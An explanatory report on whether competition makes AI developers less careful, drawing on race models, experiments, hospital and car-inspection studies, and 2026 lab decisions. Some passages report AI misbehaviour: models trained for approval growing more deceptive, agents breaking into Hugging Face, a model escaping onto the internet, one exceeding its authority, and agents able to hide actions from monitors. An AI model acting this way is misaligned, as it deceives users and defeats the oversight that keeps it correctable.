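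The greater the danger, the longer the lag that pacing can survive. In the example, with a yearly risk of 6%, pacing breaks down if the lag is longer than about 10 months. With a risk of 7.5% the limit is about 2.7 years, and with 9% it is about 6 years. At 10% or more, the firms can pace no matter how long the lag is, and below 5% they cannot pace at all. Secrecy could make firms wait longer in Hopenhayn and Squintani's research races, but here it has the opposite effect, because restraint depends on catching a cheat quickly. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps to an outside evaluator.

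This model differs from Tan's in three assumptions. Tan's game ends with the first deployment, a player can't affect the danger by waiting, and the second player gets almost nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to restraint, a leading firm can lower the danger by slowing down, and a firm that stays level with its rival keeps earning profits.

AI companies release one model after another and watch each other closely, so their situation is more like Fudenberg and Koh's version. Tan's version would fit better if a single system could give its owner a decisive and permanent lead. Firms that expected such a system would find it harder to pace as that moment approached. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that everyone knows where the safety threshold is. Real companies disagree about this, and a firm that puts the threshold higher than its rival could appear to be cheating while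 believing it was pacing.

### One lab's restraint and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much a race speeds up development. In its model, three AI companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research continues throughout, so in a slower takeoff, more is known about safety when AI reaches each level of capability, but AI also stays at that level longer.

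The starting figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and come from a scenario it wrote. In that scenario, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

Racing labs go too fast for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. Each also hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early although, as in Tullock's contest, the rivals together gain nothing from competing for it. Gan removes these reasons one at a time. (The 37 months in the table comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

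| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs count all of their own hazard but still compete for the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs count a third of their own hazard, and the prize goes by lot | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the best speed for the labs together | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

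The common rule almost stops capability research, and takeoff continues mainly because the labs' computing power keeps growing. A milder rule that delayed arrival by at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

Racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 6% under the common rule to 75%, a difference of 69 percentage points. The share due to the contest depends on whether Gan first removes the contest or the labs' neglect of the hazard they impose on one another. Removing the contest while the labs still ignore two-thirds of their hazard lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference. If the labs already count all of their own hazard, removing the contest lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the difference. The two shares average 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%,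 and the labs' neglect becomes the larger cause.

Gan also asks what happens if only one lab slows down.

| Share of computing power to which one lab limits its research | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe if only that lab slows | Chance of catastrophe if all three adopt the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One lab that limits itself alone achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Most of this comes directly from making one of the three labs less dangerous. If its rivals had stayed at 50% when it almost stopped, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61%, and their response lowers that by only about another 4 percentage points. A pledge by all three would not hold without enforcement, because each could improve its chance at the prize by speeding up again.

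One firm's restraint can achieve far more in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Gan's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced system is dangerous and firms can respond to each other as they go, so a leader that slows down removes all the danger for a time and may lead both firms to slow down permanently. In Gan's model, every lab's system is dangerous and each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff. Restraint by one company is therefore more promising if that company is well ahead and its rivals can see what it is doing.

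Devoting more computing power to safety only partly substitutes for a limit on speed. If every lab has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers audits but not speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before.

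The labs would also slow to the pace set by the common rule if each published all its capability research immediately, because none could get ahead while they all had the same findings. In practice, companies publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The main weakness of Gan's estimates is that nobody has measured how much an early arrival helps a lab to win. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and sets the strength of the contest to match, so that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the contest were half as strong, the labs would spend only 8% on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. The 18 months is therefore an assumption of the model, and the 69 months shows how much slower the labs would go under a common rule if the other assumptions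 are right.

How much of the labs' speed is due to the contest depends on the same assumption. Labs that faced a 75% chance of catastrophe and cared about surviving would need a strong reason to go so fast, and the contest is the only such reason left in the model. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the neglected hazard are enough to push labs past the assumed speed without any contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are between 5% and 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, and Gan argues that an estimate that did should be higher.

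## Whether competitors take less care

Most models of AI races assume that developers gain speed by giving up some safety. In experiments and field studies where people and firms faced a similar choice, competition made them less careful or less honest in some settings and improved quality in others.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player forward one step, and an Unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.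 Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player got 50 if they were level.

Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. For a winner who had always played Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It was half that for a winner who had played Unsafe half the time.

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe will tie and earn 59 points. A single Unsafe move wins outright at a risk of only 10%, so the player can expect about 99 points. Playing Unsafe in every round earns only 12 on average. The player therefore does best by being slightly less careful than the rival.

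The analysis covers 338 people and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round on. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

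The researchers added the 10% group later. South Africans made up 69% of that group but only 23% of the 60% group, so the groups may have behaved differently partly because of who took part. The difference in behavior is not statistically significant in an analysis that controls for nationality.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that participants responded to their rival's last move. When a participant had just played Safe, their odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played Unsafe in that same round. That would turn a 50% chance into 65%. The type of analysis they had planned in advance gives a weaker effect of about 1.3 times, which narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

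The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each additional step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect is just significant when the analysis controls for the participant's first move (p = 0.048), but not when it doesn't (p = 0.113). After a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, with leaders slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

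Every participant competed against a rival for the same prize, so the experiment shows how people respond to each other within a race, but it cannot show whether racing caused them to choose Unsafe. Someone developing a technology alone might also have chosen Unsafe because it paid more.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, compared people who were competing with people who were not. They ran 45 experiments designed by different research teams, with more than 18,000 participants, and found that competition made behaviour slightly less moral on average. The effect varied considerably between designs, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single experiment.

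### Language models trained to win approval

Companies can also train an AI system to win customers and, without intending to, may teach it to mislead them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They instructed the models to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

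A model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or story. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated twenty people, who each chose the message they preferred, and El and Zou trained the first model on the winning message. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people would say about the two messages. Each trained model then competed against the model as it was before this training, and GPT-4o checked the messages against the original descriptions, biographies and articles.

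The table gives the results of the second method. The last two columns show how often the messages contained misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for elections and social media).

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | False or misleading before training | False or misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
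| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the trained model was both more successful and less honest. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which won more often and became more accurate. Qwen's social media posts changed most, and disinformation in them became almost three times as common. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although silicone wasn't in the product description. Several of the other changes were small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches, for example, rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, and its pitches were hardly any more popular.

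The paper's summary mixes results from different models. It pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's 22% rise in disinformation. Disinformation rose 26% with Llama.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. Training again made the models more successful. Misleading sales claims rose by an average of 18%, and populist language in the campaign statements by 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell by about 6%. With the original audience, these last two had risen by 25% and 22%.

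The improvement in sales pitches seems real. In El and Zou's study, people shown pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

It is less clear that competition made the models dishonest. El and Zou did not vary the amount of competition, and they trained each model on the better of its own two drafts. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a model learns to win approval. Competition may encourage companies to train models this way, but a company with no competitors could do the same to sell more.

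The simulated audience also had little chance of catching a lie, because it saw the messages but not the facts behind them. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on other knowledge, might punish false claims and so reduce the problem.

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest later work is *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which includes cases where a model deals with customers for a business. One model it tested deceived in 21% of cases initially, 23–25% after training that favoured the business and 17–18% after training that favoured honesty. The researchers treat these differences as suggesting the direction of the effect, not confirming it.

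### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Researchers deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on largely objective measures, such as how fine a detail the data can show. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these scores to measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein.

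They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would receive. The prediction used what scientists knew before starting, such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Scientists worked less carefully on the proteins they considered more important. Teams were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to race each other on these more promising proteins. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse in quality. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, a typical structure of a less promising protein is better than about three-quarters of the structures of promising ones.

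Hill and Stein tested whether structures of promising proteins were poorer because those proteins are harder to work on. Allowing for complexity made little difference to the results. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to cover as wide a variety of proteins as possible. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they had less reason to worry about coming second. If difficulty explained the poorer quality, their work on promising proteins should have suffered just as much, but the link between promise and poorer quality was weaker in these groups.

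Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, in which they randomly varied how much competition a project seemed to face. Researchers who believed that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Unlike Fernández Domingos and Han, Hill and Stein could separate the effect of competition from that of the work itself, but their survey didn't measure what researchers actually do.

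Other teams later repaired most of the damage by producing better structures of the same proteins. This usually required a completely new experiment, costing about $120,000, so it would have been cheaper for the first team to take longer. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions.

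Scientists rushed even though the rewards for winning were not much greater than those for losing. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that winners of these races got more attention than losers, but losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

A scientist who hurries would still prefer the result to be good, but the owner of a polluting car usually wants a garage to test it badly. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price.

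Garages could compete by letting cars pass. For example, a mechanic can erase the stored fault codes just before a test. The test fee is small compared with the profit from servicing a car, which may be more than $1,000 a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Each additional garage within a fifth of a mile (about 320 metres) raised the pass rate by between 0.07 and 0.12 percentage points, depending on which other factors the researchers took into account. The average pass rate was 93%, so even at the lowest figure, about one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

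Several comparisons suggest that competition was responsible for the leniency. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. Garages in their first year, which had few regular customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

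The effect in New York, a tenth of a percentage point, may be small only because most garages there already had many rivals. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) examined more than 15 million inspections in Chile, where about half the local markets had a single firm. The government decided when a competitor could enter, so the researchers could follow the same cars and firms before and after.

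After a competitor arrived, the existing firm's overall pass rate for car inspections rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part rose from 90% to about 95%, so the firm failed only half as many polluting cars. Air pollution near these markets rose by about 20%. Firms began passing more cars at least six months before the competitor opened, perhaps to have a reputation for leniency by then.

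The increase was largest where a firm gained its first competitor, and further competitors made much less difference. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competing firms, they also found almost no effect. Because most of the harm came with the first rival, a study that counts rivals in an already crowded market can miss it.

Beyond some point, adding competitors might even reduce misconduct. Barahona and colleagues find some support for this in Chile. In their model, a firm with many rivals may gain too little from leniency to justify the risk of losing its licence. *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition* mentions an experiment in which moderate competition was more likely to produce unethical behaviour.

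Car inspections are one of several cases in which a firm's customers benefit from its dishonesty. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that credit ratings, which the rated companies pay for, rose when a third agency entered the market. They also describe American transplant centres that exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list for livers. Because competing centres did the same, patients received livers much as they would have if every centre had been honest.

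Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared cars' actual emissions with the competition their makers faced. The study found that carmakers cheated more where competition was fiercer, both across the industry and among similar models.

### Hospitals that compete for patients

Competition often improves quality. Bennett and colleagues themselves cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets facing more competition kept more goods in stock, though other studies found the opposite among factories and retailers. The best-known research concerns hospitals, where worse care can kill patients.

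England introduced competition between hospitals twice, with different results. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and family doctors, and could negotiate prices. Buyers could see how long patients waited, but hospitals' death rates were not public. In "Competition and Quality" (2008), Propper, Burgess and Gossage found that hospitals with more competitors shortened waiting times, but that more of their heart attack patients died.

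From 2006, patients needing a planned operation could choose between hospitals. The government now set the price, and the health service gave patients more information about quality. "Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?" (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that deaths from heart attacks then fell faster in areas where hospitals faced more competition. "Death by Market Power" (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) reached a similar conclusion and found that the improvement did not raise costs.

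Critics pointed out that heart attack patients arrive by ambulance, so they can hardly compare hospitals' death rates first. Competition could have saved their lives only if hospitals improved more generally while trying to attract other patients. "The Impact of Competition on Management Quality" (Bloom, Propper and colleagues, 2015) provides some evidence for this. It found that English public hospitals with more competitors were better managed. But hospitals have more competitors in cities, and city hospitals may have been improving for other reasons.

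The two reforms also differed in several ways, so they do not show whether fixed prices or better information mattered more. Competition under fixed prices does not always improve care. In the United States, where the public insurance programme Medicare pays hospitals fixed prices for treating older people, Kessler and McClellan (2000) found that competition reduced deaths among heart attack patients in the 1990s. But Gowrisankaran and Town (2003) found that competition for Medicare patients in the Los Angeles area increased deaths, possibly because the fixed price left hospitals too little profit to make those patients worth attracting.

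### Care that customers can see and want

The New York garages and the English hospitals after 2006 both faced fixed prices and competed by giving customers more of what they wanted, which was a passing result for drivers and better health for patients.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers a year and makes a profit of $800 on each. It spends $200 per customer on extra care, so it could make $1,000 on each if it stopped. If a rival is nearby, 400 customers will move to whichever firm offers more of something they want. The table shows how much the firm's yearly profit would change if it dropped the extra care while its rival continued as before.

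| What customers think of the extra care | No rival nearby | Rival nearby |
|---|---|---|
| They can see it and want it | +$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| They cannot see it | +$200,000 | +$320,000 |
| They would rather not have it | +$200,000 | +$600,000 |

When customers can see the care and want it, the firm loses 400 of them by dropping it. When they can't see it, the firm does best to drop it and spend the $200 on something they do notice, such as shorter waits, which gains it 400 customers from its rival. English hospitals seem to have done something close to this in the 1990s. When customers would rather avoid the care, as drivers do with a strict emissions test, dropping it gains the firm 400 customers and saves the $200.

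A firm without a rival would also save money by not taking care, so something else has to deter it, such as a fine or the risk of losing its licence. If this penalty costs the firm an expected $300,000 a year, a firm on its own still takes care in every case, but a firm with a rival stops unless customers can see the care and want it. This would explain why inspections in Chile became much more lenient when a second firm arrived, even though the rules had not changed. Without any penalty, a firm takes care only if it has a rival and customers who can judge the difference.

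Chile's safety checks are a partial exception. Drivers have good reason to want working brakes, yet the safety pass rate rose by about 5 percentage points, as much as the emissions pass rate. But accidents did not increase. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers find out about mechanical faults anyway and repair them later or drive more carefully until they do. Drivers have no similar reason to repair a car that only pollutes other people's air.

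Being able to check quality is also not enough if the people choosing between competitors reward something else. Any structural biologist can look up the quality of a protein structure, but credit still goes mainly to the team that publishes first. Better measurement would do little to slow such a race unless journals and employers also gave more credit for careful work published second.

When customers don't want careful inspections, informing them may make matters worse, since a driver with a dirty car could use a list of garages' pass rates to find the most lenient one. Barahona and colleagues instead propose having firms compete for a contract to do all the inspections in an area. They estimate that having several firms raises vehicle emissions by 31% in Santiago and 19% in the rest of Chile. If several firms have to remain, the government could assign each driver to one of them and tax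 switching.

AI developers' customers can see some kinds of care much better than others. A company that uses a chatbot to answer its own customers will soon notice if the chatbot is rude or invents refund policies, and can switch to another supplier. The company cannot easily tell how thoroughly the developer tested for rare failures, and if those failures would mainly hurt other people, it may not be willing to pay or wait for extra testing.

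## What AI companies have deployed and withheld under competition

A company that releases a model soon after a rival may be reacting to that rival, or it may simply have finished the model. The best evidence of deployment pressure would be a case where a company already had a capability, had a reason to withhold it, and decided to release it when a rival acted. Such clear evidence is rare in the AI industry because companies choose which reasons to give and rarely publish their internal discussions.

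Experts expect the pressure to do harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) asked 272 of them in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous capabilities as the most severe. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as before. But these ratings are forecasts, and they don't identify any decision that competition changed.

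### Decisions that followed rivals

Google's response to ChatGPT comes closest to a clear case of competition pushing a company to deploy what it had withheld. Google had announced a chatbot model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in December Google's managers told staff that wrong answers could damage the company's reputation. The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and on 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Bloomberg later reported, from employees' accounts, that a manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready.

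However, Google also learned from ChatGPT's release that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes. That might have made Google worry less about its reputation even if it had not feared for its search business. In Hoppe's model too, the second firm to adopt a technology learns from the first whether it works.

By April 2025, OpenAI seemed to be the company in a hurry. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, in the Financial Times, reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test new models for dangers, down from months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Competition and automation may both have shortened testing, but automated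 tests are best at finding failures that somebody has already thought of.

In the same month, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what safeguards its most capable models need. Under one clause, if another developer releases a system with capabilities that OpenAI rates "High" or "Critical", without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

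The reasoning resembles Tan's cancellation effect, because one company's caution removes less of a danger that a rival has already created. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 8, and a careless rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards at 3. The clause would let OpenAI drop to 4 if this added little risk. If every other company had the same clause, each could drop to just above the least careful one. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to affect its standards, but not that this has happened. OpenAI would have to say publicly if it used the clause.

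Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy, first published in 2023, had included a pledge to pause the development of more capable models if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The new version dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

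Under this rule, whether Anthropic will stop depends partly on the size of its lead over competitors. Motives other than competition may also have contributed to the rule. In 2023 the pledge concerned models that did not yet exist, but by 2026 keeping it might have meant halting work on a product that brought in billions of dollars. A monopolist would also have disliked halting that work, but it would have lost fewer customers by waiting.

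### The dispute with the Pentagon

Also in February 2026, Anthropic lost a customer by refusing to change its terms. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article based on reporting by Politico, describes the refusal slightly differently, saying that Anthropic would not allow certain offensive operations.

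Within hours of the breakdown at the end of February, a rival, OpenAI, announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and that it had been trying to calm the dispute.

The pressure therefore did not change Anthropic's decision, but Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI out of the Pentagon's classified work. How much the refusal achieved depends on what OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If those limits work as well as Anthropic's would have, the Pentagon changed supplier without getting the uses Anthropic had refused. The pressure came mainly from a government customer, which can do more to a company than take its business elsewhere.

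### What waiting costs

Anthropic published a prospectus on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Lawyers put almost every conceivable problem into a prospectus, so the warning alone gives little indication of how large the slowdown might be.

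TechCentral.ie reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter, and that no company's model had stayed on top for long. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts that quarter's revenue at $16.8 billion, so the new models were earning roughly $1 billion a week.

If a company releases a new model six weeks late and customers meanwhile move a tenth of their roughly $6 billion in spending to a rival with something better, the company loses about $600 million. If they move half, it loses about $3 billion. But if all the rivals are six weeks late too, customers have nowhere better to go, and the company loses much less.

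Older models also lose value as prices fall. OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Anthropic has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of sales at its early 2026 rate. It owes most of that regardless of how well its models sell.

The same prospectus warns that new models may arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

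### Models that companies held back

Despite these costs, companies have withheld some of their most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an October post on X in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

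That estimate comes from Amodei, who gave it months later, when his company had good reason to want to look responsible. Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to offer such a large model to everyone. Still, four months is a long time in an industry where 80% of a company's revenue can come from its latest models. Anthropic's lead probably helped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the firm that slows down alone is the one that is ahead.

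On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, for cyberattack skills. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyberattack requests, and it kept the full capabilities for a small group of testers (*Path to Astra*, 2026, and other announcements). Withholding a feature loses a company much less business than withholding a model, because most customers who want help with a spreadsheet or a program don't mind if the model refuses to help with cyberattacks.

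OpenAI also paused some of its training twice. In July a swarm of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skills. On 18 August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September a research model got onto the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again.

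OpenAI used the second pause to set teams of agents to work on breaking out of its research systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found flaws that nobody had known about, and OpenAI repaired them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the company restarted both training and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. ("Frontier" models are the most advanced ones.)

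These pauses show that companies can sometimes stop despite competition, but they were a response to accidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so carrying on unchanged would have exposed it to lawsuits, regulation and further break-ins. A firm with no rivals would have had much the same reasons to stop, although it might have taken longer than 11 days.

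On 28 September, during the second pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release a new flagship in response. Its decision is some of the best evidence that a rival's release doesn't always force a company to release its own model.

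But OpenAI released another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Sol, at about the same time. A company with several models can hold back one that fails its tests and compete with another. There is no public evidence that OpenAI hurried Sol to replace Astra, and it may have planned both releases long before. Either way, OpenAI gave up less by withholding Astra because it had Sol to sell.

In each of these cases, and in a delay Anthropic announced in November, the company held back one thing while something else went ahead.

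| What the company held back | For how long | What it did around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | February to June | Gave selected organisations access to a preview |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Released GPT-6.1 Sol |
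| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | At least six weeks from November | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

### Models at work inside the company

An AI company can benefit from a model it never sells, because the model can help build the next one. If a company decides that its best model is too dangerous for customers, research may be the model's main remaining use. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

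AI already seems to be speeding up AI development a lot. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the difference. The estimate covers one company and only tasks with clear instructions, which are the ones AI does best.

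At that speed, a pause recovers only part of the time that safety researchers have lost. If a company doubles its pace but stops completely for six weeks of the year, the other 46 weeks still produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

Outsiders know much less about these internal uses than about public releases. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Anthropic has disclosed that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

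Monitoring inside a company can also fail. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had since repaired every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products. METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs when The Straits Times reported this in October.

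Secrecy makes it harder for companies to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh found this for capabilities that a firm develops out of its rival's sight. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted its training three weeks earlier. A rival that had slowed down to match OpenAI and relied on its announcements could have kept waiting for those three weeks while OpenAI was training again.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei calls for legal "speed limits" on the internal use of models, to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic has started with its own rule, a 14-day wait after it trains any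 model that advances the frontier.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out 48 days apart. If the company finished training a new frontier model every 48 days and its researchers had to wait 14 days to use each one, they would have to use the previous model 29% of the time. With a 60-day wait, they would never have the newest model, because its successor would be ready first. The longer wait could therefore considerably slow the feedback from one model to the next, though researchers could still use older models that are very capable.

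Both rules depend on separating safety work from capabilities work, and the two overlap. For instance, a method that stops a model from cheating on its tests may also make it a better programmer. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety.

### Attempts to slow down together

By mid-2026, Anthropic had said that it would slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called that "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse. In July, the idea of a shared slowdown took its name from a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

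The race among AI companies seemed to pause for a few weeks in August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. But he noted that the companies had no formal agreement to hold back. Each might have had its own reasons for delay, such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, in which case the lull could end as soon as one company solved its problem.

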